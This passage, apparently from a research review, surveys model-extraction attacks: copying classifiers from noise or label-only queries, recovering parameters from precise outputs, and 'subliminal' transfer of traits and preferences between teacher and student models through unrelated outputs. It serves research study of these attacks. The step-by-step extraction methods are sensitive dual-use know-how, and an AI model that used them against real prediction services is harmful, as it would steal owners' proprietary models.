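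Each target's best copy was the one with its own architecture, which hides part of the pattern. Without those three pairs, the mean accuracies are 26.1%, 24.4% and 13.7%, which fall in the order that Zhang and colleagues describe. But the drop from 26.1% to 24.4% is too small to trust, because the table gives only the best test accuracy observed for each pair, and when the same paper repeated a noise attack with 10,000 queries, the copies scored 32.9% ± 8.0. The results support only the conclusion that the AlexNet target was hard to copy from noise.

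AlexNet's accuracy probably doesn't explain why its copies were on average 20 points less accurate than LeNet's, since AlexNet itself beat LeNet by only about 40 test images in 10,000. It also had ten times as many parameters as LeNet and forty times as many as the MLP. Size or depth seems a likelier cause, though three targets are too few to separate its effect from that of accuracy. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) offers some independent support. It failed to distil a whole 20-layer network from Gaussian noise but succeeded with small, shallow pieces of it, and argued that deep networks compute functions too complex to recover from unstructured inputs.

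In the 2021 paper, a more accurate target did not produce a worse copy when the queries were real photographs. A ResNet-18 copy without pre-training reached 21.8% accuracy when the target was 78.4% accurate on Caltech-256, and 22.4% when the target was 85.2% accurate.

### What the answers to noise contain

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the information that soft labels carry about unfamiliar inputs. A classifier given noise still has to divide its probability among ten kinds of clothing. It might give 60% to "bag", 25% to "shirt" and small amounts to the rest. Another noise image contains slightly different accidental edges and patches, so the probability of "shirt" might rise a little and that of "sandal" fall. These changes depend on the features that the target uses to recognise real clothes, so a copy that learns to reproduce them has to develop similar features. But if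 the target gives nearly all its probability to "bag" for every noise image, the changes barely affect the copy's training loss. On this account, more accurate targets produce worse copies because they concentrate more of their probability on one class.

The researchers tested whether soft labels can teach a copy classes that are absent from the queries. They removed whole classes from the Fashion-MNIST training images, used the remaining images as queries, and measured recall, the share of test images from the removed classes that the copy classified correctly. In a stricter version, they also dropped every image for which the target gave any removed class a probability above 10%.

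| Classes removed | Recall | Recall without the images above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 16.9% |

With eight classes removed, the copier could send only images of shirts and bags, but the copy still recognised more than two thirds of the trousers, shoes, coats and other items missing from its training data. Recall fell to 16.9% when a filter also removed the images that hinted most strongly at the missing classes. Having less data may explain part of that fall, because many shirts look like T-shirts or coats and the filter would have discarded them. The paper doesn't report how many images were left.

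When the copy trained on shirts and bags named an unseen class, it was right 84.4% of the time, so its main problem was naming those classes too rarely rather than confusing them. Hinton and colleagues had found the same problem with handwritten digits. Besides the student that never saw a 3, they trained one on only 7s and 8s, and it got 47.3% of the test digits wrong. Its error rate fell to 13.2% after they lowered the two parameters that made it favour 7 and 8, which suggests it had learned much more about the other eight digits than its original answers showed.

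Queries can also be images unrelated to the target's task. Zhang and colleagues queried a clothing classifier with handwritten digits from MNIST, and the resulting copy reached 66.7% accuracy on clothing, higher than any of the nine copies trained on noise.

This is good evidence that a copy can learn from a target's probabilities on unrelated inputs, but none of it compares a target that concentrates its probability on one class with a target that spreads it out. The paper also doesn't report how concentrated its three targets' probabilities were on noise. An accurate target can still spread its probability out, so the idea that higher accuracy leads to worse copies remains a guess.

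Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, varied the sharpness of the soft labels while keeping the teacher the same. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. They stopped training some teachers when they had memorised their sums but not learned the general rule. Each student received soft labels for some of the memorised sums and was tested on the rest. At temperature 10, a student with enough labels got every held-out sum right. Like the teacher, it still failed on sums outside the teacher's training set, so it had learned the teacher's memorised answers rather than arithmetic. At temperature 0.1, which makes soft labels almost hard, the choice of teacher no longer made a difference.

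Sharper output probabilities can therefore reveal less information about a target even when its accuracy is unchanged, although these queries were ordinary sums, not noise. Raising the temperature recovers much of that information if the probabilities are precise.

### Accurate targets that noise did copy

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer copied a much more accurate target in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019), two years before the Fashion-MNIST study. The target was a small convolutional network from the documentation of Keras, a machine-learning library, and they trained it separately on four sets of images of the same size. The copier knew the target's architecture, saw its full output probabilities and sent it 600,000 images of random black and white pixels, ranging from almost all black to mostly white.

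| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| notMNIST (letters) | 88.62% | 10.47% |

Here the most accurate target gave the best copy, and the least accurate gave one no better than guessing. This doesn't show that accuracy helps, because the datasets differ in difficulty, and Roberts and colleagues propose the ratio between the target's and the copy's accuracy as a measure of a dataset's complexity. But the results do show that high accuracy doesn't prevent copying from noise. The closest comparison with the 2021 study is Fashion-MNIST, where the target was more accurate than all three of that study's targets and the copy was better than all nine of its copies.

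In the same experiment, the top label alone would have given a copier little information. The Fashion-MNIST target classified only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers, so a copier who received hard labels would have had 12 examples of that class, none of which looked like a shoe. Even with probabilities, the copy classified most footwear as sandals. However, an even spread of labels does not guarantee a good copy. The notMNIST target assigned at least 3,950 noise images to each letter, and its copy still gave nearly every test image the same label.

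The type of noise can matter more than anything about the target. In a smaller test on MNIST with 60,000 queries, Roberts and colleagues obtained these copies:

| Noise | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform (every grey level equally likely) | 11.72% |
| Normal (bell-shaped distribution) | 68.79% |
| Gumbel (skewed distribution) | 70.03% |
| Black or white with equal chance | 76.58% |
| Ising model (neighbouring pixels tend to match) | 98.02% |

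The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, and its images contain blotches, while the other kinds contain only isolated dots. Convolutional filters respond to groups of neighbouring pixels, so blotches probably make the target's answers vary in more useful ways. Zhang and colleagues don't report the distribution of their white noise or the number of queries used to train the nine copies. If the noise distribution happened to suit LeNet better than AlexNet, that could explain much of the difference between those targets.

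Noise can also harm the copy directly. Many newer networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals using averages collected during training. *The Knowledge Within* (2019) points out that a copy trained on Gaussian noise collects the averages of noise, and so fails on real images. The original LeNet and AlexNet don't use batch normalisation.

### Learning digits from outputs that have nothing to do with digits

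In all these experiments, the copy learned from the probabilities of the classes it was meant to recognise. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can gain the teacher's ability from outputs unrelated to the task if the two networks start with the same random parameters. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues describe the experiment and examine why it works.

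The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits through training on the digit outputs alone. This training also changes the auxiliary outputs, because they are computed from the same hidden layers. The student starts from the parameters the teacher had before training and learns, using only noise as input, to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs. The experimenters then test the student on real digits using its digit outputs, which they never trained.

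In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. The students classified an average of 55.28% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% by chance, and single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a smaller network, with 75.16% accuracy for a student that shared the teacher's starting parameters and 9.52% for one that didn't.

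Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. The squared-error case, which Li and colleagues work through in more detail, is short. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's parameters after one small step from the shared start, and let the matrix $J$ say how much each parameter affects the outputs that the student will match, for some input. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

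$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same parameters, the student's training step can't move against the direction of the teacher's, whatever the inputs are or the outputs mean. The student moves at least partly in that direction unless the teacher's training left those outputs unchanged. Since the teacher's step reduced its errors on digits, the student's step tends to reduce its errors too. The student's direction is no longer guaranteed if the two start from different parameters, because the gap between their outputs then mostly reflects the different starts rather than what the teacher learned.

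Real training takes thousands of steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora measured the overlap throughout training and found it positive on 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student still matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10.14%. The small overlap therefore caused the learning.

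The student and teacher need to share less than the theorem requires. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers, so that the two networks shared only their output layers. Learning became less efficient but still worked with enough auxiliary outputs, even when the teacher was an MLP and the student a convolutional network. Giving the digit outputs new random weights reduced the student's accuracy to chance, because nothing in its training could adapt those weights to its hidden layers. This is consistent with the failure Li and colleagues saw, since a student with a wholly different initialization also has different output layers.

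More outputs and more queries both improved the student's accuracy, up to a point. When Brockers and colleagues used very many noise images, the student reached about 83% accuracy with a single auxiliary output. With 1,000 images per round of training, its accuracy didn't exceed 29% even with extra outputs.

Li and colleagues also found that noise transferred more ability than real digits, apparently because random pixels activate more of the network's hidden features. This finding holds for MLPs with a shared initialization. Brockers and colleagues had to use noise with smooth patches for their convolutional students, which is consistent with the success of the Ising images.

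### A more accurate teacher and a worse student, at constant size

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, kept the architecture fixed and changed only the teacher's learning rate, the size of its training steps. Each row averages five runs:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.00003 | 87.2% | 55.6% |
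| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

Between 91.9% and 96.6% accuracy, each more accurate teacher produced a worse student. Neither size nor accuracy can be the reason here, because the teachers at 94.3% and 94.8% were almost equally accurate, yet the first one's student scored 54.3% and the second one's was at chance. Chauhan and Shah attribute the decline to how far the teacher's parameters had moved from the starting point it shared with the student. Larger training steps moved them further, until the student's untrained digit outputs no longer fitted the features it was learning.

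The teacher's outputs remained about as informative, but the student could no longer use the information. The auxiliary outputs carried an estimated 1.84 bits about which digit an image showed at a learning rate of 0.0003, and 1.79 bits at 0.01. Averaging the outputs of five teachers with different starts had a similar effect. The information stayed at 1.84 bits, but the student's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 19.8%.

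This can't explain the Fashion-MNIST table, because those copies learned the class outputs directly and didn't need to start from the same parameters as the target. An extractor will rarely know the random parameters a private model started from. But if the owner built the target by fine-tuning a public model, the extractor can download the same one.

### Shared starts in language models

The usual test with language models is whether a preference transfers from teacher to student. For example, a teacher that prefers cats generates lists of numbers, and a student trains on them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when both were built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. For Qwen students of four other sizes, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage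 points, and no preference transferred between Qwen and OLMo, a separate family of models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, including different sizes and families, but it was much weaker than when student and teacher shared a model. They ran thousands of students and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control student. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students passed this test when they shared the teacher's model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. An effect that small would be easy to miss in an experiment with a few students.

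Abilities are harder to pass on than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary skill that no other model could have. The model's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The researchers then trained a student, built on the same Qwen model, on this teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with digits and task-related words filtered out. When the training data included the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the true data. With only the text, they explained none, although the student did learn to answer with four numbers. Training on text alone did improve a skill that the student already partly had. Its accuracy at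 counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on answers to unrelated questions from a model that counted letters well.

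## Overfitted targets and targets trained to resist adversarial examples

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on new images even if one has memorised its training images and the other has learned to ignore small changes to them. Such differences affect how well a copier can reproduce a target's answers, and sometimes make a less accurate target easier to copy than a more accurate one.

### Membership inference and stealing

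A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting makes membership inference easier. In this attack, someone tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. A classifier might give the correct class a probability of 99.9% for a photograph it has memorised, but only 80% for a similar one that was not in its training data. An attacker who sees both answers can guess which photograph the classifier was trained on.

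Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *ML-DOCTOR*, compared the success of this attack with that of model stealing. They trained 20 targets, one for each combination of five architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-19, Xception and a small convolutional network called SimpleCNN) and four datasets. Two of the datasets were Fashion-MNIST and STL10, a set of colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The other two, UTKFace and CelebA, contain photographs of faces. The UTKFace targets predicted race, and the CelebA targets recognised combinations of heavy make-up, a smile and an open mouth. The copier knew the target's architecture, sent the target new images from the same dataset, and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned.

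The targets most vulnerable to membership inference were generally the hardest to copy. Across the 20 targets, the correlation between membership inference accuracy and copy fidelity was −0.821. With ResNet-18, for instance, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST, where the targets overfitted least, and 52.4% on STL10, where they overfitted most.

Yang (2022), in *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, found the same negative relationship among 12 target models but gave no coefficient. This result is a weak check because Yang used the same four datasets, three of the same architectures and the same stealing method.

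### Why the correlation doesn't isolate overfitting

Liu and colleagues measured overfitting as training accuracy minus test accuracy. All 20 targets had a training accuracy of 100%, so this measure equals the target's error rate on test images. We therefore can't tell from its correlation with copy quality whether memorisation or inaccuracy made a target hard to copy. Inaccuracy alone might explain the correlation, since Raj and Varma's copies usually agreed less with less accurate targets.

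The datasets differ in other ways too. The choice of dataset accounts for about 97% of the variation in test accuracy among the 20 targets, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between the four datasets. Liu and colleagues argue that complex datasets make targets overfit and also make it harder for a copier to gather suitable training data. The number of queries also varied, because the researchers gave the copier a quarter of each dataset, which was about 17,500 images for Fashion-MNIST but only about 3,250 for STL10.

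Memorisation could still hinder copying. To memorise an unusual image, a network may have to bend the boundary between two classes around it. This also changes the network's answers to some new images nearby. The network's answers to other images reveal little about the bend, just as they reveal little about a target's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues think they got this result because a copier usually lacks the target's training images and so can't learn the answers that the target memorised. But when the copier queried the target with 70% of the target's training images instead of new ones, SimpleCNN copies had lower fidelity on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the target was too confident about images it had memorised, so its probabilities contained little information beyond the label. The copier also had 30% fewer images, which could have lowered fidelity.

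### Reducing memorisation on the same dataset

A better test varies the amount of memorisation while keeping the dataset and architecture the same. Liu and colleagues did this on UTKFace and CelebA by changing the number of epochs (passes through the training data). As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, membership inference became more successful and model stealing became less successful. Neither changed much after that. This is better evidence that overfitting hinders copying, although longer training also tends to make a target's answers more confident.

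They also trained SimpleCNN targets with DP-SGD, a method that limits how much each training image can change the model and adds random noise to every update. Membership inference then did no better than guessing. The table compares these private targets with ordinary ones:

| Dataset | Training | Target's accuracy | Fidelity, new images as queries | Fidelity, target's training images as queries |
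|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 70.6% | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| | Private | 65.4% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.3% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| | Private | 83.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| UTKFace | Ordinary | 81.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |
| | Private | 69.8% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| STL10 | Ordinary | 51.6% | 66.3% | 52.5% |
| | Private | 34.7% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

On CelebA, the private target was 5.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but its copy's fidelity was 10 points higher. The private target was right on only 65.4% of the test images, so even if the copy matched all of those answers, at least 24.9 points of its fidelity came from shared mistakes. The target was wrong on the other 34.6%, so the copy reproduced at least 72% of its mistakes. These mistakes probably followed simple patterns that another network could learn. The private target may also have given a few common answers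 most of the time, which would make it easy to copy.

Fidelity fell on the other three datasets, and it fell most where private training reduced the target's accuracy most. This may be because private training makes a target easier to copy by reducing memorisation but harder to copy by lowering accuracy. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

The last two columns also help explain why the target's own training images made poor queries. Using them lowered fidelity by 2.6 to 13.8 points for ordinary targets, but by at most 2.4 points for private ones. The copier had 30% fewer images in both cases, so having fewer images can't easily explain most of the loss for ordinary targets. Memorised, overconfident answers are a more likely cause, unless the private targets were so simple that the missing images hardly mattered.

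In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary VGG-19 target with a smaller VGG-11 trained partly on VGG-19's probabilities. Their accuracy on STL10 was nearly equal, at 58.7% for the VGG-19 and 58.8% for the VGG-11. The VGG-11 was less vulnerable to membership inference, and its copy had a fidelity of 61.8%, compared with 58.9% for the VGG-19's copy. On Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, switching from the ordinary target to the one trained on probabilities changed fidelity by less than one point.

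### Copying adversarially trained targets

An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the classifier learns to resist them.

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested whether adversarial training also makes a target easier to copy. They compared one ordinary ResNet-34 with eight adversarially trained ones on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They created the adversarial examples with two methods, each at four strengths. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step, while PGD takes a series of steps. The copier sent the target ImageNet photographs, most of them unrelated to house numbers, and trained a VGG-16 copy on the probabilities the target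 returned.

| Queries | Copy's accuracy, ordinary target | Copy's accuracy, mean for eight robust targets | Fidelity, ordinary target | Fidelity, mean for eight robust targets | Fidelity, range for robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 61.9% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 59.7–65.8% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 75.1% | 72.0% | 75.6% | 72.6–78.7% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 84.6–87.4% |

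The ordinary target was 96.14% accurate, and the robust targets were 96.33% to 96.54% accurate. This difference of at most 0.4 points can't plausibly explain a gain in fidelity of up to 8.3 points. The robust targets gave better copies in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but their average advantage in fidelity shrank from 4.8 points with 15,000 queries to 1.3 points with 50,000.

Khaled and colleagues report that, across SVHN, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, copies of robust targets reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary ones, with less than 75% of the queries. The SVHN figures suggest a smaller saving, since no copy of a robust target did as well after 25,000 queries as the ordinary target's copy did after 50,000.

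The researchers give no measure of variation between runs, and they list identical results for two targets at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which is probably a clerical error. Adversarial training also enlarged the training set, so part of the advantage could come from the extra images rather than from robustness.

A robust target can still be hard to copy. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, copied two CIFAR-10 targets after the same type of adversarial training, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet. They used a copying method that chooses its queries to find the boundaries between classes:

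| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-18 copy's accuracy | ResNet-18 copy's fidelity | WideResNet copy's accuracy | WideResNet copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 71.24% | 82.12% | 74.30% | 84.64% |
| WideResNet | 86.86% | 72.06% | 78.84% | 75.76% | 82.38% |

Copies of the less accurate target, a ResNet-18, had higher fidelity than copies of the more accurate WideResNet. Matching architectures don't explain this, since even a WideResNet copy agreed more often with the ResNet-18 target than with the WideResNet target. Copies of the WideResNet were slightly more accurate, though, so it was the better target for theft but not for reconnaissance.

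### Whether the copy is robust too

Khaled and colleagues found that copies of robust targets resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did, and better than copies of ordinary targets. But they made the adversarial examples to fool the target, and they acknowledge that images designed to fool one network often fail against another. A copy can therefore pass this test without being robust.

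Li and colleagues attacked the copy directly. Their ResNet-18 target correctly classified 51.62% of test images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. A copier who sent it ordinary images and received only labels obtained a copy with 81.58% fidelity on unaltered images. However, the copy correctly classified only 3.22% of images altered to fool it. High fidelity on ordinary images doesn't mean the copy is as robust as the target. Two classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph even if their decision boundaries lie at very different distances from those photographs.

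Better queries can recover some of the robustness. Li and colleagues adjusted each image until the current copy gave similar probabilities to all ten classes, then queried the target for its label. The copies kept about the same fidelity and classified almost 30% of attacked images correctly. The best copies needed about 500,000 queries, because the copier altered and resubmitted the same 5,000 images in every epoch. A copy of an ordinary target made with this method wasn't robust, so the robustness must have depended on the target's answers, not just on the altered images.

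*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) achieved more without any real photographs. Yuan and colleagues trained an image generator, altered its images to make the copy uncertain, and used only the target's labels. Li and colleagues had pushed the copy towards equal probabilities for every class, which tends to produce images where all the classes meet. Yuan and colleagues instead let each image move towards any boundary, including one between just two similar classes. Their CIFAR-10 copy was 77.86% accurate on ordinary images (4.71 points below the target) and 39.51% accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks (8.40 points below the target).

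### Why robust targets might be easier to copy

One possible reason is that adversarial training smooths the boundaries between classes. A copier with few queries has to guess the target's answers for inputs between those queries, and smooth boundaries make the guesses more reliable. This fits the larger advantage that Khaled and colleagues found with fewer queries, but they didn't measure the boundaries. More robustness doesn't always make copies more faithful. With 15,000 queries, fidelity rose with the strength of the adversarial examples over the first three levels, then fell at the fourth. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the WideResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, but its copies were less faithful.

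Robust targets may also give less confident answers, whose probabilities reveal more about how the target groups the classes. This idea fits the results for overfitted targets, whose overconfident answers seem to have made poor training data. But Li and colleagues argue that a robust target's uncertain answers are harder to learn from. When they sent ordinary images, training on the target's full outputs gave 82.22% fidelity, barely above the 81.58% from training on labels. Khaled and colleagues used only probabilities, so repeating their experiment with labels would show whether the advantage depends on confidence.

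The third possibility is that robust targets produce more informative outputs for unfamiliar images. Such a target might respond to the shapes in an ImageNet photograph, while an ordinary one responds to faint pixel patterns that another network would struggle to learn. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They altered an image from one class until a network represented it internally in nearly the same way as an image from another class. Separately trained networks agreed more often about these altered images when the networks were more robust.

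However, Klabunde and colleagues found that separately trained networks agreed less on ordinary images as their robustness increased. This makes it unlikely that robust targets are easier to copy simply because all robust networks give the same answers. The disagreement seemed to arise mainly in the final layer, which turns a network's internal features into classes. When the researchers replaced that layer with a new one trained on the same features, the networks agreed more often but became less accurate.

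None of these networks was trained on another's outputs, so the study doesn't test copying. A direct test would copy the same ordinary and robust SVHN targets twice, once by querying them with house numbers and once with unrelated photographs. If robust targets were easier to copy than ordinary ones only with the unrelated photographs, the likely reason would be their outputs on unfamiliar images.

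## Labels against probabilities

How much a copier gains from seeing probabilities instead of labels depends on the target and the queries. Probabilities cut the number of queries needed to copy the simplest classifiers by a factor of fifty or more, but they can help very little when the target is an image classifier and the copier has plenty of suitable photographs to query it with.

### One equation per answer

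Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability. With weights $w$ and bias $b$, the probability of the first class is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

which can be rearranged as

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=w\cdot x+b$$

A copier who receives the exact probability can compute the left-hand side, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this to copy such models completely in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough if no equation follows from the others.

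Here are three queries to a target with two features:

| Query | Probability | Left-hand side | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b=0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1+b=1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | $w_2+b=-1$ |

The bias is therefore 0 and the weights are 1 and −1.

From labels alone, the copier would learn only that (1, 0) belongs to the first class and (0, 1) to the second. The point (0, 0) lies exactly on the boundary, so its label depends on how the target breaks ties. With more queries, the copier could locate the boundary as precisely as it likes, but it could never learn the scale of the weights. Weights of 5 and −5 would give every input the same label as before, but the probability at (1, 0) would be 0.993 instead of 0.731. This difference matters if the copier needs the target's confidence, for instance for membership inference, but not if it wants only the labels.

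Tramèr and colleagues compared labels with probabilities on models trained on small, mostly public datasets. The table gives the average number of queries and the resulting fidelity. Softmax regression is logistic regression for three or more classes.

| Target | Queries with probabilities | Fidelity | Queries with labels only | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 2,050 | Nearly exact |
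| Softmax regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | Over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

The label-only method in the first row finds the boundary by binary search, where each label halves the interval that contains it. It needed about 50 labels per unknown. Fifty halvings locate a point to about one part in $10^{15}$, which is close to the precision of an ordinary 64-bit number, so a single full-precision probability provides roughly as much information as 50 labels. A less precise copy can require fewer labels. Tramèr and colleagues reached 99% fidelity with 827 labels by repeatedly training a copy and querying the inputs on which it was least certain.

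Softmax regression can be copied with fewer than the 260 queries used. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is also linear in the input, so $d+1$ exact answers should be enough however many classes there are. Tramèr and colleagues instead solved the equations by numerical optimisation and sent about as many queries as the model had parameters.

### Rounded answers

Real services return a limited number of digits. If the target in the example rounded to two decimals, 0.731 would become 0.73 and the copier would compute a weight of 0.995 instead of 1. Rounding causes larger errors near 0 and 1. A published 0.99 can stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the left-hand side of the equation could be anywhere between 4.18 and 5.29. A copier can partly avoid this by choosing inputs for which the target's probability is near 0.5.

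In tests on softmax regression, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels. Tramèr and colleagues don't report how many extra queries would make up for the lost digits. An owner can also alter the probabilities deliberately, which misleads a copier more than rounding does.

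Rounding matters more for decision trees, where the copier uses the probability to tell which part of the tree an input reached. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and ends at a leaf, which has a fixed label and confidence score. Small changes to the input usually lead to the same leaf and score, so the copier has no equation to solve. But if every leaf has a different score, the score identifies the leaf. The copier can then change one feature at a time until the score changes, to find the tests that lead to each leaf.

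On BigML, a machine-learning service, this attack used 1,722 queries to recover a 26-leaf tree for credit decisions exactly. Another tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and the copy matched 92.45% of its answers on test data. The match rose to 100% when the copier left some features blank, which BigML allowed. Rounding the scores to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on several trees, because more leaves then had the same label and score.

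### Why a trained copy is never exact

For larger networks, copiers usually train a copy on the target's answers instead of solving for the parameters. Training limits how exact the copy can be, even if the answers are detailed. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment described earlier, Jagielski and colleagues could not raise fidelity on ordinary test images above 93.7%, even when they matched the target's starting parameters and the order in which it saw its data.

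Two copies trained on the same answers but from different starting parameters can give different labels to a new image. At least one of them must then disagree with the target, and the copier can't tell which from the answers it collected. Such images tend to be unusual examples of their class. Fixing only the starting parameters gave a fidelity of 93.1%, fixing only the order of the data gave 93.2%, and fixing neither gave 93.4%, so fixing either one alone made no noticeable difference.

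Randomness in training affected fidelity more on adversarial examples and random inputs than on ordinary images. Matching both the target's starting parameters and its data order, which a copier won't normally know, raised fidelity from 67.1% to 73.6% on adversarial examples and from 60.2% to 65.7% on random inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theorem about deep networks with random parameters. The theorem covers learning methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. To copy a random network faithfully, these methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with its depth. The theorem shows that more layers can make learning from answers much less efficient, but it doesn't show that trained networks are equally hard to copy, because their parameters aren't random.

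### Reading the parameters from precise outputs

A copier can avoid the randomness of training by recovering the target's parameters directly. The method of Jagielski and colleagues relies on ReLU, a common rule under which a hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Graphed against its input, the output of a network of such units consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease is where one unit switches on or off.

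A network with a single input and a single hidden unit shows the idea:

$$g(x)=2\max(0,\,3x-6)+1$$

The output is 1 until $x$ reaches 2, and then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$. A copier who sees precise outputs can find the point where the slope changes and measure the change, which determines the whole function. The copier can't tell whether the input and output weights are 3 and 2 or, say, 1 and 6, but with the bias adjusted to match, both versions compute the same function.

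The copier uses many inputs to measure how the slope changes in every direction around a crease. These measurements give the weights that feed one hidden unit, up to scale and sign. The copier repeats this for each unit, works out the signs, and then fits the output layer by least squares.

The attack needs logits as 64-bit numbers because it compares outputs for very similar inputs, and rounding would hide the differences. It also assumes a single hidden layer with fewer units than the network has inputs. Even perfect logits don't make every network recoverable with a reasonable number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero except in one tiny region. If that region depends on three pixels, each with 256 possible values, a copier might have to try roughly 16.8 million combinations to find it.

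Later researchers extended direct recovery to deeper networks. By 2026 they had demonstrated it end to end on trained networks of this kind, but still with access to the raw outputs.

### Recovering parameters from labels alone

Labels don't reveal creases that lie inside a single class's region. But the boundary between two classes bends where it crosses a crease, and a copier can find that boundary from labels by binary search. The copier can then follow the boundary and measure its direction on both sides of each bend, which gives much the same information about the hidden units as probabilities would. After recovering the first layer, the copier can treat that layer's outputs as the inputs to the second and repeat the procedure.

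Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first label-only attack that could in theory reproduce a network's behaviour exactly. The number of queries it needed grew polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the network's size), but its running time grew exponentially. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, reduced the running time to polynomial growth too and reported recovering nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. On trained networks, however, the step that found the signs of the weights used the target's internal values, which a real copier couldn't see.

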